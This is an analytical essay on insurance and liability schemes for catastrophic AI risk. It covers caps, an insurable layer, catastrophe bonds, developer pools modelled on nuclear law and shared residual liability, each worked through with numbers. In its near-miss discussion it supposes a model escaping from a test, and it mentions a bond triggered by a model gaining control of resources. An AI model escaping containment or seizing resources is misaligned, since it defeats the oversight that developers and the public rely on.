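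The argument depends on the assumption that spending on safety is inelastic for very large risks, meaning that beyond some point, greater potential liability does not lead to more precautions. To see what this requires, suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident by one in 10,000, and the developer could pay the full $1 trillion. The precaution is worth $100 million a year to a developer with unlimited liability, but only $20 million to one whose liability is capped at $200 billion. The cap makes no difference if the precaution costs $10 million or $200 million a year. If it costs $50 million, the developer buys it only without the cap.

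So the claim holds if hardly any precautions fall in that middle range. That seems unlikely, because a developer can nearly always hire more security staff, test for longer or release more slowly. The limit also removes any reason to reduce the size of the worst accident, say from $1 trillion to $300 billion.

Trout's second condition is that the limit should be well above what the liable companies could pay, so that it removes little deterrence beyond what bankruptcy already removes. A limit could plausibly have met this condition for start-ups in 2024. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion in early 2025, but it sold shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. To meet Trout's condition now, the limit would have to be much higher for several developers.

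Trout's 2025 article argues that competition is probably making developers release products faster and more widely than is good for society. If so, some of the slowdown in activity he wanted to avoid in 2024 would be a benefit.

### Requiring only what private capital can pay

Weil would require insurance only for harms that private insurers could pay for, which he calls the insurable layer. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, and the insurers would judge which models were safe. He does not think insurance can deal with the rest, because in an extreme catastrophe an insurer is as judgment-proof as the developer and so has no more reason to take care than a paid auditor.

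This would spare officials from judging each model, as he says, but they would still have to decide where the insurable layer ends, and he gives no figure. Trout's evidence suggests it could end at $500 million, where today's insurers would stop selling cover, or near $20 billion, the most that any company seems able to insure commercially.

When the policy starts to pay also matters. According to Trout, Weil would prefer cover that begins only after a developer has used up its own assets, which keeps the developer fully exposed to smaller losses. If a developer had $131 billion on hand, as Anthropic had before its share sale, such a policy would pay nothing for a $10 billion accident. Its insurer would therefore have little reason to inspect for anything less than a disaster. A policy that pays after a modest deductible would give the insurer a reason to help prevent ordinary accidents,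 but it would make the developer somewhat less careful.

For losses above the layer, Weil suggests that developers share the liability or that the government provide a backstop. The federal terrorism insurance programme is one model. It limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, half the cost of the $200 billion cyberattack in Henderson and colleagues' extrapolation and less than 1% of the cost of COVID-19. Weil notes that Congress could choose another limit.

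*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) also combines compulsory private insurance with federal reinsurance for extreme events, but its industry pool would pay for frequent, smaller losses, which private insurers compete most willingly to cover. Developers would therefore share the losses that least need sharing, and the government would have to start paying at a lower level of loss.

Weil's other tool for extreme risks is a penalty for near misses. Suppose a model escapes from a test and does little damage, but a court finds that the escape had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The court could order the developer to pay $1 billion in punitive damages. This would replace damages too large for anyone to pay with smaller amounts that developers could pay. The court would still need to estimate the probability and size of the loss, and experts cannot agree on either. California and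 New York also generally do not let insurers pay punitive damages.

### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also raise cover from investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose that amount. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond matures.

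The bonds could be better security than a promise to pay from a developer or its rivals, because the money is there from the start and nobody has to collect it after an accident.

Reti and Weil estimate how much five large developers could raise. They assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want four to six times that as extra compensation. The coupon is then

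2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

They also assume that each developer would pay $10 million a year, or $50 million in all. Dividing that by the coupon gives the cover:

$50 million ÷ 0.14 ≈ $350 million, and $50 million ÷ 0.10 = $500 million.

This is the total for all five, so it comes to $70 million to $100 million each. They call it a floor and think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

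The estimate mostly reflects what developers might be willing to spend. The $10 million is based only on the facts that developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, and that Anthropic earned $10 million in less than three hours in the first half of 2026. The expected loss is also a guess, because there is no loss model from which to calculate it.

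| Changed assumption | Total cover for five developers |
|---|---|
| None | $350 million to $500 million |
| Expected loss of 1% a year | $710 million to $1 billion |
| Expected loss of 5% a year | $140 million to $200 million |
| Each developer pays $50 million a year | $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion |
| Investors want ten times the expected loss as extra compensation | About $230 million |

The last change is quite possible. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a storm does not usually move the stock market. An AI catastrophe would probably bring down the shares of AI companies on the same day, so investors would lose on both the bonds and the shares. Reti and Weil acknowledge this and suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Investors would presumably demand a higher coupon to cover the cost of those bets.

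At 10% to 14%, the bonds would also cost more than the 6% to 10% that insurers mentioned to Trout, but they would add to whatever coverage insurers sell.

The event that releases the money is hard to define. A court judgment is accurate but can take years. A measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, is quick to establish but may have little to do with what victims lost. Paying out when AI losses across the industry pass a certain total avoids arguments about whose model was responsible, but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. If a catastrophe bond were used to meet a required amount, the law would also have to ensure that the money reached victims, because an ordinary catastrophe bond protects its issuer.

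Reti and Weil would vary the coupon on each developer's bonds with an independent index of the developer's safety practices. Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk and could profit from demand for such an index. Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, regulators would learn that the danger might be greater than they had assumed. But the bonds could equally go unsold because investors did not understand the trigger.

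### Five developers and a $15 billion pool

Reactor owners' promises to one another total about $15 billion, far more than any of these sources of cover could provide. To match that total, five frontier developers would each need to promise $3 billion, 19 times what an owner promises for each reactor. If the law spread the payments over time as it does for reactors, each developer would owe at most about $470 million in any year.

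The largest developers could afford this. $3 billion was 2.3% of the money Anthropic had before its share sale. It would have been almost a quarter of OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue, in a year when OpenAI spent far more than it earned.

But if Congress copied the reactor scheme exactly, a developer rich enough to pay for the damage it caused would pass most of the bill to its rivals, and victims would get nothing extra. Suppose Anthropic caused $10 billion of damage and had $500 million of insurance. The five developers would split the remaining $9.5 billion equally, so Anthropic would pay $1.9 billion and its rivals would pay a total of $7.6 billion. Without the scheme, Anthropic would owe the whole $9.5 billion and could afford to pay it.

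A pool helps victims when the responsible company cannot pay for all the damage. If a developer with $5 billion caused $20 billion of damage, the other four members could add $12 billion, bringing the total to $17 billion.

Those four promises are less reliable than the reactor owners' because there are so few. A pool of five developers loses a fifth of its money when one drops out, while a pool of 95 reactors loses about 1% when one reactor drops out, or more if its owner has several.

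The developers are also likely to get into financial trouble at the same time, because a catastrophe at one could turn customers, regulators and investors against them all. Suppose each of the four other developers has an 80% chance of being able to pay its $3 billion. Victims would receive $9.6 billion on average, whether or not the developers' finances are linked. If each developer's ability to pay is independent of the others', there is a 97% chance that at least two can pay and about a one in 600 chance that none can. If either all of them can pay or none can, the chance that none can is one in five.

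Alphabet and Microsoft would make the pool steadier because they have other businesses. A regulator could also ask each developer to back its promise with cash or a letter of credit. This would cost more before an accident, but payment afterward would not depend on share prices.

### Sharing only what the responsible firm cannot pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a design that avoids the subsidy to rich developers. In the strictest version, the developer that caused the catastrophe pays until it has nothing left, and the other developers cover only the excess. The design is modeled on the American state funds that collect money from surviving insurers when an insurer fails.

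If Anthropic caused the $200 billion cyberattack and could pay $131 billion, four other developers would owe the remaining $69 billion, or about $17 billion each. Friedman doesn't cap their shares, so a loss on the scale of COVID-19 would bankrupt the whole industry and still leave most victims unpaid. Capping each share, as the reactor law does, would make the developers' promise to pay more believable but leave the largest losses unpaid.

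Friedman argues against making a developer exhaust its assets first, because the developer might be close to a major advance in safety and its bankruptcy could send its models and staff to less careful organizations. The law could instead start shared payments at a fixed sum and treat the other contributors' payments as loans. Loans seem better for a company that can recover, because victims get money quickly and the company still has to repay it.

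Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as computation, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. Suppose the four surviving developers have scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and together owe $12 billion. The first would pay $4.8 billion. If it had halved its score beforehand, it would have paid $3 billion. If such an accident has a one in 1,000 chance each year, the $1.8 billion saving gives the developer an incentive worth only $1.8 million a year on average to lower its score.

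The inputs Friedman lists also measure a developer's size more than how careful it is. A large developer with excellent security could owe more than a small, reckless one, and better algorithms would make the computation figure outdated. Adding results from independent safety audits would help.

Friedman mainly hopes that developers would monitor one another. They know the technology better than any regulator, and they could agree on common tests or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour. He would protect such agreements with an antitrust exemption if necessary. But AI developers compete fiercely and guard their methods, whereas nuclear utilities in different regions seldom compete for customers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds that many AI labs reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for anyone to verify their claims. Developers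 would need a legal right to inspect one another, probably through a shared body like the nuclear institute, and safeguards against using inspections to slow a competitor down.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would share liability more narrowly. Every frontier developer that helped build the AI model could be liable for the full damage, and those that paid could recover part of it from the others. This would help if a small company modified a rich developer's model and caused a disaster. If one company had built the model alone, its competitors would owe nothing.

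### When insurers lose their appetite

A required amount tied to the insurance available on the market could stagnate, as it has for reactors, or fall just after an accident has shown that the danger is real. A compulsory pool would partly solve this, because the government would decide the amount and insurers could not withdraw. Shared payments by developers do not require insurers.

Another answer is to have insurers estimate a loss even if none of them would cover it. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. A regulator could then learn what insurers think a catastrophe would cost.

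Trout gives an encouraging example from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per year of reactor operation, while a government report put it at one in 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be much closer. But they had their own money at stake, unlike an insurer filling in a form about a hypothetical attack. The incidents were also common enough to show which estimate was closer, which will not be true of the rarest AI catastrophes.

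### A requirement that nobody can meet

If the law requires more insurance than anyone will sell, the requirement works as a ban. CSIS gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require ships to have liability insurance, so when the tankers could not get it, they could not unload, and Iran's exports collapsed.

Trout's deep requirement would carry this risk from its first day, because it is four times what he thinks the market can supply and it rules out captives. He accepts that stopping AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory". Congress would therefore have to set up the mutual or the compulsory pool before the requirement took effect, or start the requirement at a few hundred million dollars and raise it as capacity grew.

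Weil argues that the system is working as intended if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium. That is reasonable when the premium reflects the developer's own risk. But if no insurer will quote a price to anyone, a careful developer would have to stop along with a careless one. The law could let developers cover any shortfall in insurance with cash held in trust. A $1.5 billion deposit would have taken about 1% of the money Anthropic had before its share sale, but it could shut out a start-up that was no more dangerous.

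### When people take the minimum for enough

People can also mistake a figure in a statute for an official judgement of how much harm is possible. The shares below show how large that mistake would be. Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion.

| Money available | NotPetya, $10 billion | Larger cyberattack, $200 billion | Loss on the scale of COVID-19, $16 trillion |
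|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bonds, $500 million | 5% | 0.25% | 0.003% |
| Deep requirement, $2 billion | 20% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Five-developer pool, $15 billion | All | 7.5% | 0.1% |

Weil would leave liability unlimited, so that the required amount is only a minimum, and would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. Under the reactor law, by contrast, the sum the industry could provide also became the liability limit.

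Trout takes seriously the related worry that legislators will leave safety to insurers and never build expertise of their own. He replies that private rules often work best when companies fear that the government will step in, and that insurers have sometimes developed a safety measure and then lobbied to make it compulsory, as they did with airbags. But airbags prevented crash injuries that insurers were already paying for. Insurers have much less reason to lobby for precautions that only reduce losses above their policy limits.
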